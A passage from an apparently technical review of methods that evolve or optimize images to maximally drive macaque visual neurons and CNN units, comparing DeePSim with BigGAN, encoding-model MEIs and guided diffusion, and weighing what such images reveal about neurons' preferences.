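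When a recording site picks up several neurons, the evolved image may activate more than one of them. If one cell responds to dark spots and its neighbour to a curved edge, a generator can put both features in the right places in one picture, which few photographs do. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that their images may combine simpler features for this reason. A stronger response to the evolved image than to photographs at such a site therefore doesn't necessarily mean that any single neuron fires more than it would for its own best photograph. This explanation can't apply to Ri-10, which was a single neuron.

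An image that strongly activates the site used to evolve it may not be specific to that site. When Ponce and colleagues evolved images using the average response of a whole array, firing rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the sites in three monkeys. Testing each site with the images evolved for its neighbours would show how much of an excess response is specific to that site.

The strange look of the evolved images is weaker evidence of distortion than it may seem. The image evolved for site Ge-17, which preferred photographs of monkey faces, had a tan area with two large dark dots and a lighter patch below. Bardon and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, found that images evolved for face neurons activated them strongly even though people judged the images to look little like faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*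 reports that the neurons' preference for photographs of objects that happen to resemble faces came mainly from local parts and general features, such as dark holes or roundness, and didn't require a face-like arrangement. A model fitted only to responses to ordinary objects could capture this preference. An evolved image with dark spots on a rounded pink shape may therefore contain much of what a face neuron responds to in a photograph, even if it doesn't look like a face.

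## Two generators tested on the same neurons

The monkey evolutions described so far all used DeePSim, so we can't tell from them how much of an evolved image comes from the neuron's preference and how much from the generator. Wang and Ponce addressed this in 2026 by evolving images for the same site with both DeePSim and BigGAN in the same session. If one generator's image activates the site more strongly, the other generator's image was not the strongest possible. At most part of each image can be necessary for that activation if the two look very different but activate the site equally.

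### How the paired evolutions worked

BigGAN's images are more realistic than DeePSim's, with Fréchet inception distances of about 10 and 197, but DeePSim copies photographs more faithfully. BigGAN's distance is about 10 with codes for ImageNet's own categories and rises to about 44 with random category codes, roughly the distance between ImageNet and COCO, another photograph collection. An evolution can end between categories, so the higher figure may better describe the images it produces.

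In each recording session, the researchers chose one site that responded to images. They ran two CMA-ES searches in parallel, one through each generator, starting from 30 codes close to zero. Images from the two searches appeared in random order, so drift in the recording or in the monkey's alertness would affect both about equally. The researchers also used ten fixed reference images to check stability. Each new image appeared once, and its score was the firing rate in the usual window of 50 to 200 milliseconds. A session ended when the responses levelled off.

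Wang and Ponce kept 154 of 170 sessions (90 from monkey A and 64 from monkey B), dropping those with unstable recordings or fewer than 15 generations. The 154 sessions used 87 electrode locations, one of them nine times, so the results aren't fully independent.

### Results from V1 to PIT

An evolution counted as a success if the response in its best two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two (p < 0.01). The last column comes from Wang's thesis, which analyses the same sessions.

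| Area | Sessions | DeePSim succeeded | BigGAN succeeded | Both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 | 20 |
| PIT | 106 | 67 | 65 | 52 |

DeePSim's success rate fell from V1 to PIT, while BigGAN's rose. In PIT, both generators succeeded in 52 sessions, both failed in 26, only DeePSim succeeded in 15, and only BigGAN succeeded in 13. If the two generators' successes had been independent, both would have succeeded in about 41 sessions. Wang and Ponce suggest that signal quality and the site's general responsiveness affected both searches. Many failures in PIT may therefore have little to do with the images either generator can produce. The 28 sessions in which only one generator succeeded are more likely to reflect a real difference between the generators, though noise could also explain some of them.

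These rates measure improvement, not response strength, and BigGAN had less room to improve because its first images evoked stronger responses than DeePSim's in all three areas. Many of BigGAN's failures may have been small increases in response, since it gained 19 successes when Wang and Ponce relaxed the threshold to p < 0.05, while DeePSim gained only 2.

BigGAN's early lead is weak evidence that neurons prefer objects. With codes close to zero, DeePSim produces shapeless textures, whereas BigGAN produces a complete picture, which in one session looked like an alpaca. The first BigGAN images may have had more contrast and edges. That would explain why BigGAN led at the start even in V1, where neurons respond to small parts of the visual field. In V1 and V4, its lead disappeared within two or three generations.

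To compare the final images, the researchers divided each generation's average response by the highest generation average the site reached with either generator, so 1 is the best result in that session. The table gives the average for the last generation in sessions where both evolutions succeeded at the relaxed threshold.

| Area | Sessions | DeePSim | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | 24 | 0.898 | 0.784 |
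| PIT | 61 | 0.821 | 0.820 |

Only two V1 sessions qualified. Across all ten V1 sessions, DeePSim's final images evoked clearly stronger responses.

In V4, BigGAN's average was 13% below DeePSim's. The usual shortfall is probably larger, because the comparison leaves out the sessions in which BigGAN failed. BigGAN may have been unable to generate images that activate the neurons more strongly (a range gap), or its search may have missed them (a search gap).

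The two generators' averages in PIT were nearly equal, although the standard errors are compatible with a difference of roughly 0.06 in either direction. When Wang and Ponce included sessions with only one success, BigGAN was slightly ahead in monkey A (p = 0.025) and the two were level in monkey B. Which generator did better also varied between sites. Throughout the evolutions, BigGAN was ahead in more than 40% of PIT sessions, so DeePSim must have been ahead in others for the final averages to match.

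Wang's thesis also compares the generators by how object-like their evolved images were, rather than by firing rates. BigGAN's images became less object-like than a baseline when evolved for V4 sites, but more object-like when evolved for PIT sites. DeePSim's images became more object-like for both areas. BigGAN's tendency to produce whole objects may therefore have hindered the search in V4 but not in PIT.

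### Early and late responses

The tie in PIT also depends on when the firing is measured. Wang and Ponce split the response into 10-millisecond steps and found that DeePSim's images evoked more firing between 50 and 90 milliseconds, while BigGAN's evoked more from 110 milliseconds onwards. In V4, DeePSim's images evoked more firing from 50 to 110 milliseconds, and firing to the two sets of images was similar after that.

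The same BigGAN images would therefore appear to activate the same PIT neurons less than the DeePSim images if the measurement window ended at 90 milliseconds, but more if it started at 110. The search algorithms received only the average response over the whole window, so the scoring did not favour early or late firing.

A second analysis measured how much each time window of the response contributed to its increase during an evolution. In PIT, a larger share of the gain came at 100–110 and 120–130 milliseconds with BigGAN than with DeePSim, and a larger share came at 50–70 milliseconds with DeePSim. These differences are modest, with p-values from 0.004 to 0.035, uncorrected for testing many time steps, but they agree with the first analysis, which was corrected.

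In the thesis, Wang suggests that the late preference for BigGAN's images depends on recurrent processing, in which signals pass back and forth between neurons after the first wave of activity. That would help explain why ordinary CNNs, which process an image in a single pass, don't show the same pattern. However, the experiments didn't block or alter recurrent signals. The two generators' images also differ in contrast, colour, sharpness and other simple properties, some of which could also affect the timing.

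### A different result in CNN units

Wang and Ponce sampled 50 CNN units from each major layer of ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B6 and a version of each trained on adversarial examples, and evolved images ten times per unit with each generator. DeePSim reached higher average activations in every layer. It also reached higher activations in gradient searches on the two versions of ResNet-50, where the median activations over 97,730 runs were the 5.22 and 1.115 given earlier.

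The gap was smaller in the deepest layers. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, DeePSim's images still activated units more strongly in the final classification layer and the layer just before it, but by a smaller margin than in earlier layers.

The result in the classification layer is surprising because each output unit scores an ImageNet category, and BigGAN was trained to draw those categories and can produce, for example, a realistic goldfish. Wang and Ponce attribute DeePSim's advantage to the tendency of CNNs to rely on texture more than on shape. Repetition may also contribute, because repeating a feature often raised a category's score in the earlier experiments on fooling images, and BigGAN usually draws only one object.

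Wang and Ponce conclude that current networks lack the flexibility of PIT, where the two generators tied. But part of the difference between the networks and PIT could come from how far each search got. In deeper CNN layers, DeePSim needed more generations to overtake BigGAN. It was also slower in PIT. Successful evolutions there took an average of 22.1 generations to reach 80% of their gain, compared with 14.3 in V4 and 10.1 in V1. In PIT sessions where both searches succeeded, BigGAN needed 17.7 generations and DeePSim 22.3. Some PIT sessions may have ended before DeePSim could overtake BigGAN.

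The researchers stopped only when responses levelled off, which counts against this explanation, but a noisy search can level off far below the maximum. In their 2022 tests of search algorithms, Wang and Ponce added heavy noise to AlexNet units. CMA-ES with DeePSim then reached 55% of the highest known activation in conv2, but only 28% in fc6 and 32% in fc8. If PIT resembles those late layers, searches with DeePSim would fall much further short of the maximum in PIT than in V1. Repeating the two-generator comparison on CNN units, with realistic noise and as many images as in a PIT session, would show whether DeePSim still leads.

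Another possibility is that firing rates have a ceiling and most CNN activations don't, so two images that both drive a neuron to its ceiling would produce the same response. But V4 neurons also have a ceiling, and DeePSim still had an advantage there.

### Different pictures with similar details

The paired images usually look very different overall. In one PIT session, BigGAN's search ended with a bird-like creature on grass and DeePSim's with a brown curved surface. Both images evoked similar firing rates, and the curve of the bird's neck resembles the curve in the DeePSim image. For another PIT site, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSim produced a jumble of colours with an orange-red patch in the same place.

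One explanation is that each site responds to a local feature that both generators can draw, though in different surroundings. Another is that each site has two unrelated preferences, like the invented unit $\max(a, b)$, and each generator found one of them.

Wang and Ponce tested for shared features by predicting each site's responses from AlexNet's conv5 features, separately at each of 169 positions in the image. The positions where prediction worked best mapped the image regions that seemed to matter, and the prediction weights indicated which features mattered there. They also compared the evolved images directly, using features from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a score for how much the similarity between two images was concentrated in small regions.

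| Comparison of DeePSim and BigGAN results | Same site | Different sites |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between maps (median) | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| Correlation between feature weights (median) | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| Image similarity in ResNet-50 features (mean) | 0.414 | 0.397 |
| Local concentration of similarity (mean) | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. Given the spread of the ResNet-50 scores, a random pair of images from the same site would be more similar than a random pair from different sites only about 56% of the time (chance would be 50%). The averages for this measure include sessions in which one or both evolutions failed, so the similarity could be stronger where both succeeded.

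The maps may match partly because a site responds to only one area of the view, so even the maps of two unrelated features would overlap there. This problem affects the feature weights less, but their correlation was only 0.034.

CNN units respond without noise, so they give an idea of how similar images from different generators should be. Images made for the same unit with different generators were more alike than images made for different units, but less alike than images made repeatedly with one generator. The choice of generator therefore affects the image even when responses have no noise.

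Wang and Ponce favour the explanation based on local features. The figures support some sharing on average, but many sites could still have a second, unrelated preference. A more direct test would be to cut out the region that the two images seem to share and show it on a plain background. If this region evoked most of the original response, the rest of each image would probably come from the generator.

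Two images can evoke similar firing rates without having similar content. Across 87 sessions, the difference in average firing rate between the paired images did not significantly predict how similar the images were (correlation −0.10, p = 0.37). The difference in the time course of the response did predict similarity (correlation −0.29), but accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Two images that evoke the same average rate may activate a site at different times and through different features.

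### Testing whether BigGAN's search reached a peak

In 55 further experiments with four monkeys, Wang and Ponce checked where BigGAN's evolutions had ended. They averaged the codes of the last generation to get an endpoint $z^{*}$, then moved away from it in both directions along up to 20 lines in code space. For each line, they measured

$$r(\alpha) = f(G(z^{*} + \alpha v)),$$

where $v$ is the direction of the line and $\alpha$ the distance moved. They chose the distances so that the image changed by similar amounts along every line, and showed each of nine images five to seven times.

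The curve should be bell-shaped if the search ended at a peak and slope steadily if it stopped too early. A site that only added up weighted code values would also give a steady slope along these straight lines. A bell shape here therefore doesn't result from keeping every code at the same length, as it could in the earlier DeePSim maps.

After successful evolutions, 52% of the curves with a significant change in response were bell-shaped, compared with 25% after unsuccessful ones. We would expect this if successful evolutions usually got close to a peak. Noise may add to the difference, because sites with weak or unreliable responses are more likely to have both unsuccessful evolutions and irregular curves.

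A bell-shaped curve can still peak some way from the endpoint. According to Wang and Ponce's published figures, the endpoint evoked the strongest response of the nine images on 86 of 342 curves (25%) after successful evolutions and on 7 of 103 (7%) after unsuccessful ones. Chance would give 11%. Each image was shown only a few times, so noise could have moved many of the peaks, but some evolutions probably still had a small search gap.

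This test doesn't measure the range gap. Every image along the lines came from BigGAN, so an endpoint could activate the site more than any other BigGAN image but less than an image BigGAN can't produce. Applying the same test to the endpoints of the paired V4 evolutions would help explain the 13% shortfall there. If the response fell in every direction from BigGAN's endpoint, it would be less likely that the search had stopped before reaching a peak, though a higher peak could still exist elsewhere in BigGAN's range.

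### Differences between the two searches

BigGAN is a more complicated network than DeePSim, and its codes may be harder to search regardless of what the neuron prefers. John (2026), in *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, explains that the search is easy if a neuron's response rises steadily along some direction in code space, but harder if the response rises and falls irregularly as the code changes, because the scores then give the algorithm little guidance.

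Wang and Ponce reply that if BigGAN were simply harder to steer, DeePSim would have produced stronger responses in every area. Instead, with nearly the same search settings throughout, BigGAN went from no successes in 10 V1 sessions to 65 in 106 PIT sessions. A constant difficulty in steering BigGAN can't by itself explain that improvement.

The reply is weaker if the handicap differs between areas. Suppose BigGAN always lost 13% of the possible activation because it was hard to optimize, and DeePSim lost an extra 13% in PIT because of noise and its longer code. The two would then tie in PIT even if neurons there had no special preference for objects. DeePSim's slower evolutions in PIT make such a loss plausible, but nobody has measured its size.

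BigGAN may also be harder to search for some neurons than for others. A small change to its code can shift or reshape the whole object. For a V1 neuron that responds to a small patch of the image, this may move an edge into or out of that patch and make the response erratic. The search might then never find the exact edge the neuron responds to, even if BigGAN can draw it in the right place.

Results from CaffeNet give some support for this. Wang and Ponce tried to predict activations from a weighted sum of the code values. For BigGAN, the predictions improved in deeper layers because of the half of the code that sets the category. For DeePSim, the predictions were less accurate and showed no clear trend across layers. Ease of steering therefore seems to depend on the combination of generator and layer.

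Wang and Ponce include ease of search in the "alignment" between a generator and a neuron, so for them this is a finding rather than a flaw. But it matters a lot to someone asking whether an image misses a neuron's preference, because poor alignment could mean that the generator can't produce the preferred feature or only that the search can't reach it.

The search settings also differed slightly. Wang and Ponce used initial step sizes of 3.0 for DeePSim and between 0.06 and 0.4 for BigGAN, mainly because the generators' codes have different scales. Step size also affects the result. Wang explains that if the steps are too small, the images in a generation look so alike that noise hides the differences in response. If they are too large, the best images may belong to different response peaks, and averaging their codes may not produce a good image. Wang and Ponce tuned the step sizes on CNN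 units, and the best size could differ between V1 and PIT. For DeePSim, they also used a version of CMA-ES restricted to about 500 influential directions, which they say didn't change the outcome.

The generators also differ in architecture, training objective and code length, and Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they didn't isolate the effect of each. BigGAN's shortfall in V4 could come from its focus on objects, its realism, or a code that is too short to control local detail. Testing generators that differ in only one of these respects could distinguish between these explanations.

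The comparison also scores the two generators only relative to each other. Each session's best result counts as 1, so two images that both reach half of a neuron's maximum firing rate would score the same as two that both reach all of it. With only ten reference images per session, the experiment can't show whether either generator's images were super stimuli in a meaningful sense. It also didn't include a raw-pixel search, but without gradients, such a search would probably have stopped well short of the true maximum, as it did for late CNN units.

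A more practical check would use DeePSim's ability to copy photographs. For a PIT site that BigGAN activated more strongly, DeePSim could probably generate a fairly close copy of BigGAN's final image. If that copy activated the site more than DeePSim's own final image did, DeePSim's search must have missed a better image that it could generate. If the copy evoked a much weaker response than BigGAN's original, the details lost in copying would be the first candidates for what the site responds to.

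## Images optimized on fitted models of neurons

None of the monkey experiments described so far included a good pixel-space optimum. Without the neuron's gradient, a pixel search would make little progress in one session, so nearly every pixel-optimized image for a real neuron comes from an encoding model. Researchers fit the model to the neuron's responses to thousands of photographs, test it on held-out photographs, find the MEI by gradient ascent and show it to the animal. Many studies never show the MEI to the animal, so the activation they report is the model's prediction, $\hat f(x)$, rather than the measured activation, $f(x)$.

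### How an image can exploit the model's errors

Every prediction is the neuron's true average response plus an error:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + e(x).$$

A search that maximizes $\hat f$ favours images that excite the neuron, but also images whose responses the model overestimates. If the model's error never exceeds $\epsilon$ in either direction on any image the search may consider, the measured activation for the chosen image is at most $2\epsilon$ below the neuron's maximum among those images. This is because the model can overestimate the response to the chosen image by at most $\epsilon$ and underestimate the response to the best image by at most $\epsilon$. But researchers usually estimate the error on photographs, and a pixel search can produce images very unlike them.

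Suppose that a neuron responds to the large shape $s$ from the earlier invented unit but not to the fine pattern $h$, so $f = s$, while the fitted model has $\hat f = s + 3h$. Predictions and responses correlate at 0.99 across photographs because $h$ varies so little among them. If a pixel search can use any mixture with $s^2 + h^2 \le 1$, which limits contrast, the image that maximizes the model's output has $s = 0.32$ and $h = 0.95$. Its predicted activation is 3.16, but its measured activation is 0.32, about a third of what the best photograph evokes. A generator that kept $h$ within its natural range would produce an image that activates the neuron about three times as strongly as the pixel image.

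The opposite error is harder to notice. If the neuron computes $s + 3h$ and the model only $s$, the correlation on photographs is again 0.99. The model's optimum is $s = 1$ and $h = 0$, where the predicted and recorded activations are both exactly 1, but a different image within the same contrast limit would evoke 3.16. Showing an MEI to the animal can therefore confirm that the image activates the neuron strongly, but not that it does so more than any other image would.

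### Pushing V4 sites beyond their usual range

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo tested model-optimized images in macaque V4 in 2019. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they first matched recorded neurons to an object-recognition network by comparing their responses to the same images. They worked with groups of 5 to 40 neurons at a time. They then used the model to make images that should drive a chosen neuron far beyond its usual range.

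The neurons responded about 40% more strongly to these images than to natural ones. MIT News doesn't specify whether the comparison was with the best natural image or a more typical one. If it was with the best, the relative activation was about 1.4. Ren and Bashivan (2024), who reused the recordings in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, describe the natural images as computer-rendered objects pasted at random positions, sizes and angles onto unrelated backgrounds, so they were not ordinary photographs. Photographs chosen to suit each neuron might have produced stronger responses than these composites.

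In a second test, Bashivan and his colleagues tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours' activity low. For most of the neurons tested, they raised the target's activity with little increase in the others. The images' effect was therefore fairly specific to the target, which a high firing rate alone wouldn't show.

The model's accuracy was close to 90% for natural images but about 54% for the synthetic images made with it. Ren and Bashivan examined this loss site by site, using a model built on ResNet-50 and fitted to the natural images. They kept only sites that responded consistently when images were repeated.

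| Correlation between predicted and measured responses | Natural images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 85% of sites | 38% of sites |
| Below 0.4 | none | 40% of sites |

A model fitted to responses to some of the synthetic images predicted responses to the rest rather well, so the responses differed in regular ways that the model fitted to natural images had missed. The drop in correlation therefore can't be mainly due to a narrow range of responses. If all the synthetic images excite a site strongly, the responses span a narrow range, and errors of the same size lower the correlation more. The model fitted to synthetic images hardly predicted responses to natural images at all.

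So the model could find images that excited the neurons strongly, but it was often poor at ranking them, which is necessary for choosing the single best synthetic image. Bashivan's images are good evidence that V4 neurons can fire well above their usual level, but weaker evidence about the exact image each neuron prefers.

Ren and Bashivan compared 38 networks to see what might narrow the gap. Networks that were better at recognizing objects in unfamiliar styles of picture did not model neurons' responses to synthetic images any better. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples often did, although greater resistance didn't reliably improve the models further.

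### Single V4 neurons and matched photographs

Bashivan's team recorded from sites that could mix signals from several cells, but Willeke and colleagues, in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, isolated more than 1,200 single V4 neurons in two monkeys over 100 recording sessions. In each session, a monkey saw at least 9,000 grey-scale ImageNet photographs for 120 milliseconds each. The encoding model used features from the middle of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples and learned a separate readout for each neuron. Across all neurons, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the average response to held-back photographs.

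The search for MEIs constrained the image by blurring it slightly at every step and capping its total contrast at a level that gave pixel values like those in photographs. The researchers ran 50 searches for each of 889 well-predicted neurons and kept the images that reached at least 90% of the highest prediction for that neuron. Only 19,688 of the 44,450 images passed, so even with gradients, more than half of the searches ended over 10% below the highest prediction for the same neuron.

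Willeke and colleagues tested the MEIs with a loop similar to the one Walker and colleagues had used in mice in 2019. After showing a monkey the photographs, they sorted the spikes, fitted the models, picked the six best-predicted neurons and made their MEIs, all while the recording continued. Later that day, they showed the monkey the MEIs and recorded the same neurons' responses. Reviewers for the journal eLife considered this check a key strength because studies based on encoding models often omit it.

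The comparison photographs were unusually well chosen. The researchers cut pieces out of 5,000 new photographs, using the outlines of each neuron's MEIs as masks, and matched the pieces' contrast to the MEI's. They then used the model to pick the seven pieces with the highest predicted responses from 50,000 candidates per neuron.

In 55 neurons from one monkey, the MEIs evoked stronger responses than these pieces of photographs ($p = 3 \times 10^{-8}$). Higher contrast, a better position or a less cluttered surround can't explain the difference, though all three could have helped the DeePSim images in earlier experiments. The test appears to have averaged over each neuron's seven pieces, so it doesn't show how often the MEI evoked a stronger response than the best piece. A search of a million photographs might also have found more effective pieces.

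The predictions matched the measured responses much better than in Bashivan's experiment. For these 55 neurons, the correlation was 0.61, both for ordinary photographs and for the set of MEIs and photograph pieces. This may be partly because the test included only the six best-predicted neurons from each session. The adversarially trained network probably helped too, and the blur may have as well, by removing fine patterns like those that caused errors in the invented model. The test set also included MEIs and photograph pieces made for other neurons. Most of these were weak stimuli for the neuron being tested, and it is easier to predict that a neuron will respond more to its own MEI than to another neuron's than to rank several strong images.

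These results may not carry over to neurons that the model predicts badly, and V4 has many such neurons. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, encoding models reached a correlation of 0.4 for 98% of the recorded V1 neurons but only 52% of those in V4. Before testing in a monkey, there is therefore generally more reason to trust an image optimized for a V1 neuron than one optimized for a V4 neuron.

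*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes images optimized on a model to differ from a mouse neuron's MEI while still activating the neuron strongly. The researchers also changed the MEI in random directions. The randomly changed images were closer to the MEI in pixels than the optimized images were, but evoked only 55% as strong a response. Closeness in pixels is therefore a poor guide to activation in real neurons as well.

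### Evolved images against model-optimized ones in IT

Neither V4 study compared its images with images evolved using the neurons' responses. Ponce and colleagues made this comparison at two posterior IT sites in monkey Ri (Ri-10 and Ri-12), in a supplement to their main experiment.

In four sessions, they evolved images through DeePSim while recording responses to natural images. For each site and session, they fitted a model to the natural-image responses as a weighted sum of AlexNet's fc6 features. They then used gradients to optimize images on these models in three ways: over pixels, over pixels with random shifts to discourage fragile patterns, and over DeePSim's codes.

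In a fifth session, the monkey saw 1,418 images, including the evolved, model-optimized, and best and worst natural images. Each appeared 25 to 36 times, which limited the effect of chance variation in single responses. Across both sites combined, the evolved images evoked significantly stronger responses than the images optimized over pixels or over DeePSim's codes ($p < 0.001$).

The result for DeePSim's codes is the most informative because the evolved images came from the same generator. The generator's range therefore can't explain why the model-optimized images activated the sites less. An inefficient search is also an unlikely explanation, because gradients make a search more efficient. The model predicted higher responses to the images optimized on it than the sites gave, so errors in the model most likely led the search to the wrong images.

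The evolved images are also arrangements of pixels, and they produced higher activation than the optimized pixel images, so the model-based search missed stronger pixel images. Random shifts increased the pixel images' measured activation, which suggests that some of the model's errors involved patterns that depended on exact position.

The models predicted neurons' responses to natural images fairly well, but overestimated responses to images optimized on the models and underestimated responses to evolved images. The single-neuron underestimate mentioned earlier came from a separate test with about 2,500 natural images and 244 evolved ones. The researchers found it again with another neuron and other network layers.

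I wouldn't conclude from this that evolution generally works better than modelling. The comparison covers two sites in one animal, and the models were simple ones from 2019, built on a network without adversarial training. Evolution also used thousands of responses to generated images, while the models learned only from responses to natural ones. Refitting the models with responses to the first round of optimized images, then optimizing again, would have made the comparison fairer. A better encoding model might also have reversed the result.

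### Steering a diffusion model with a predicted response

If pixel searches exploit a model's errors, a learned model of images might help them avoid the worst errors. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tried this by combining a diffusion model trained on ImageNet with encoding models of the V4 neurons that Willeke and colleagues had recorded. Their method, energy-guided diffusion, resembles the diffusion guidance described earlier for CNN units.

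At step $t$ the diffusion model has a partly noisy image $x_t$ and predicts the noise in it, $\epsilon_\theta$. An encoding model fitted to clean photographs can't be trusted on a noisy image, so the method first estimates the finished picture:

$$\bar x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0 when the image is nearly all noise and close to 1 when it is nearly clean. The encoding model predicts the neuron's response to $\bar x_0$, and the computer works out how to change $x_t$ to raise that prediction. It then adjusts the noise estimate:

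$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta - \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t} \hat f(\bar x_0).$$

The diffusion model removes $\tilde\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon_\theta$. Because the gradient is subtracted from the noise, removing the noise adds the gradient to the picture. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues scaled the gradient to length 1, so $\lambda$ alone sets the strength of the guidance. With $\lambda = 0$, the picture would be ordinary and unrelated to the neuron. As they raised $\lambda$ from 1, the predicted activation increased and the neuron's preferences had more weight relative to the image's realism.

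For 90 neurons, they compared the method with gradient ascent over pixels, using two kinds of encoding model. One was the ResNet-based model from the V4 study. The other, which I'll call the attention model, used a small CNN trained from scratch on the neural data, with a readout that can change which part of the image it uses. Both searches had the same contrast limit. Every activation is a prediction from models that were not used to make the image, either a second set of the same kind or a set of the other kind.

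| Image made on | Image scored on | Gradient ascent | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet model | another ResNet model | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| ResNet model | attention model | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| attention model | another attention model | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| attention model | ResNet model | 4.42 | 5.50 |

Guided diffusion did better in every row, by 3%, 19%, 39% and 24%, although the 3% lead in the first row could be chance ($p = 0.08$). It was also 4.7 times as fast, taking 46 seconds per image.

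The 39% lead has two possible explanations, neither of which means that diffusion beat the true pixel optimum. Gradient ascent either stopped too early, perhaps because of its blur, or raised the prediction through quirks of the first attention model that the second didn't share. In the latter case, the pixel image may have scored higher than the diffusion image on the first model. The published averages don't show which explanation is correct.

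Rows scored on the same kind of model show how much an MEI's activation depends on the model used to make it. On the attention model, diffusion images made with the ResNet model reached 62% of the activation of those made with another attention model (6.53 against 10.56). On the ResNet model, images made with the attention model reached 47% of the activation of those made with another ResNet model. Both kinds of model had learned from the same neurons. A living neuron differs from both, so an MEI could easily lose as much activation when shown to the animal, and this test wouldn't reveal errors that the two models share.

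The two models' MEIs usually showed the same preferred feature, but the attention model's were about 10% smaller on average. An experimenter with only one model could not tell from the MEI whether its size reflects the neuron or the model.

With weaker guidance, the method produces what Pierzchlewicz and colleagues call most exciting naturalistic images. They made these for 150 neurons, at twice the contrast limit used in the table. The predicted activations were on par with those of a selection of highly activating photographs, a relative activation of about 1. The result therefore doesn't show whether images must be less realistic to activate neurons more than photographs do.

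Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did not show these diffusion images to monkeys, but expected them to drive real neurons at least as well as images from gradient ascent. They compared model predictions with recorded responses to synthetic images only once, using 48 older MEIs made by gradient ascent on the ResNet model. The attention model predicted these responses better than the ResNet model did, which supports the attention model.

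### Diffusion images after 2023

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown monkeys diffusion images optimized for the neurons being recorded. Newer work has mostly extended the predictions.

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used an encoding model to predict how 438 V1 and 205 V4 neurons would respond to 1.2 million photographs. For each neuron, they selected the 15 photographs with the strongest predicted responses and the 15 with the weakest. A language model described these photographs and summarized what seemed to excite the neuron, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 made new pictures from that summary. The researchers adjusted the pictures' position, size and orientation to suit the neuron, then used the encoding model to predict its responses to them. For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, these predicted responses exceeded the 95th percentile of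 responses to natural images. Responses to random photographs did so for about 10% of the neurons.

A verbal summary can't convey a pattern of static, so this method prevents the crudest way of exploiting a model, but not every way. If the encoding model wrongly gives high scores to pictures of fur, it will select furry photographs, the summary will mention fur, and the same model will give the result a high score. The 95th percentile is also a modest target compared with a super stimulus, since 60,000 of 1.2 million photographs lie above it.

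In *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) guided a diffusion model with existing recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques. They looked for the visual meaning of activity patterns across many neurons, such as an object's pose, rather than the image that most strongly activates each neuron.

The closest test in a living brain was done in people. Henderson, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative modeling tools for characterizing human higher visual cortex*, used an encoding model of brain-scan data to guide a diffusion model towards images for particular visual regions. In a new scanning study, the target regions responded strongly and specifically to these images, which could also activate one of two face-selective regions more than the other. Guided diffusion can therefore produce images that have their predicted effects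 in a brain. But a scan pools the activity of many neurons, and an image can strongly activate a whole region without being close to optimal for any single neuron in it.

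## Tests of whether the generated image shows the real preference

An image can activate a neuron strongly and still give a wrong idea of what the neuron usually responds to. To check this, researchers need evidence about the neuron's preference that doesn't come from the search that produced the image. They have obtained it by choosing the preference in advance, measuring it separately, or testing whether the generated image predicts responses to new photographs.

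### Networks trained on altered photographs

DeePSim learned from ordinary photographs, so it might give every image natural colours, sharp detail and a sensible layout, whether or not the unit responds to them. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with DGN-AM, their gradient search through DeePSim. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's design, each on 2,000 categories, half of them the usual ImageNet categories and half containing altered ImageNet photographs. They altered the photographs by randomly rearranging the quarters of each one for the first network, swapping the red, green and blue channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third.

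Images generated for output units trained on ordinary photographs often showed coherent objects with realistic colours and crisp textures. Images for units trained on altered photographs showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. In each comparison, both groups of units belonged to the same network, and their images were made with the same generator and search method, so the difference must come from what the units had learned. The generator, DeePSim, therefore doesn't force a natural layout, natural colours or sharpness on every image.

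However, the test favoured the method. Each network had to tell ordinary goldfish from cut-up goldfish, so training encouraged units to respond to the alteration itself. A unit in an ordinary network may depend on layout only slightly, which would give the generator more influence over the layout in the image. DeePSim can also draw all three alterations. If the altered photographs had carried a fine checkerboard pattern, which DeePSim tends to suppress, the generated images might have shown the objects without it. Viewers could not have told from the images that the pattern was missing.

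Nguyen and colleagues also asked why the images generated for some categories showed patches of texture instead of whole objects. They took five such categories (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest) and moved the photographs with a standard view of the whole object into five new categories. They then trained a network on the resulting 1,005 categories. Their supplement shows that the images generated for the new units included whole buses with wheels and windows, and standing terriers. Images for the units trained on the remaining photographs still showed mostly fragments.

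DeePSim can generate a whole terrier when that is what a unit responds to most. Only 4% of the original Irish terrier photographs showed the standard view, compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird that DGN-AM had drawn whole. The percentage doesn't perfectly predict whether an object will be drawn whole, since cups (18%) usually came out as fragments and joysticks (19%) usually came out whole.

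Hidden units have no category labels, but Bolei Zhou and collaborators had already studied some in a network trained to recognize scenes. They slid a patch across photographs to find which regions a unit's response depended on, then asked people to name what those regions had in common. DGN-AM's images generally fitted those names. For a unit labelled as responding to television screens, the images also showed people on the screens. The people might be part of the unit's preference or something DeePSim added. Hiding the people in photographs of televisions and measuring the unit's response would help to decide.

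### Faces and unfamiliar networks

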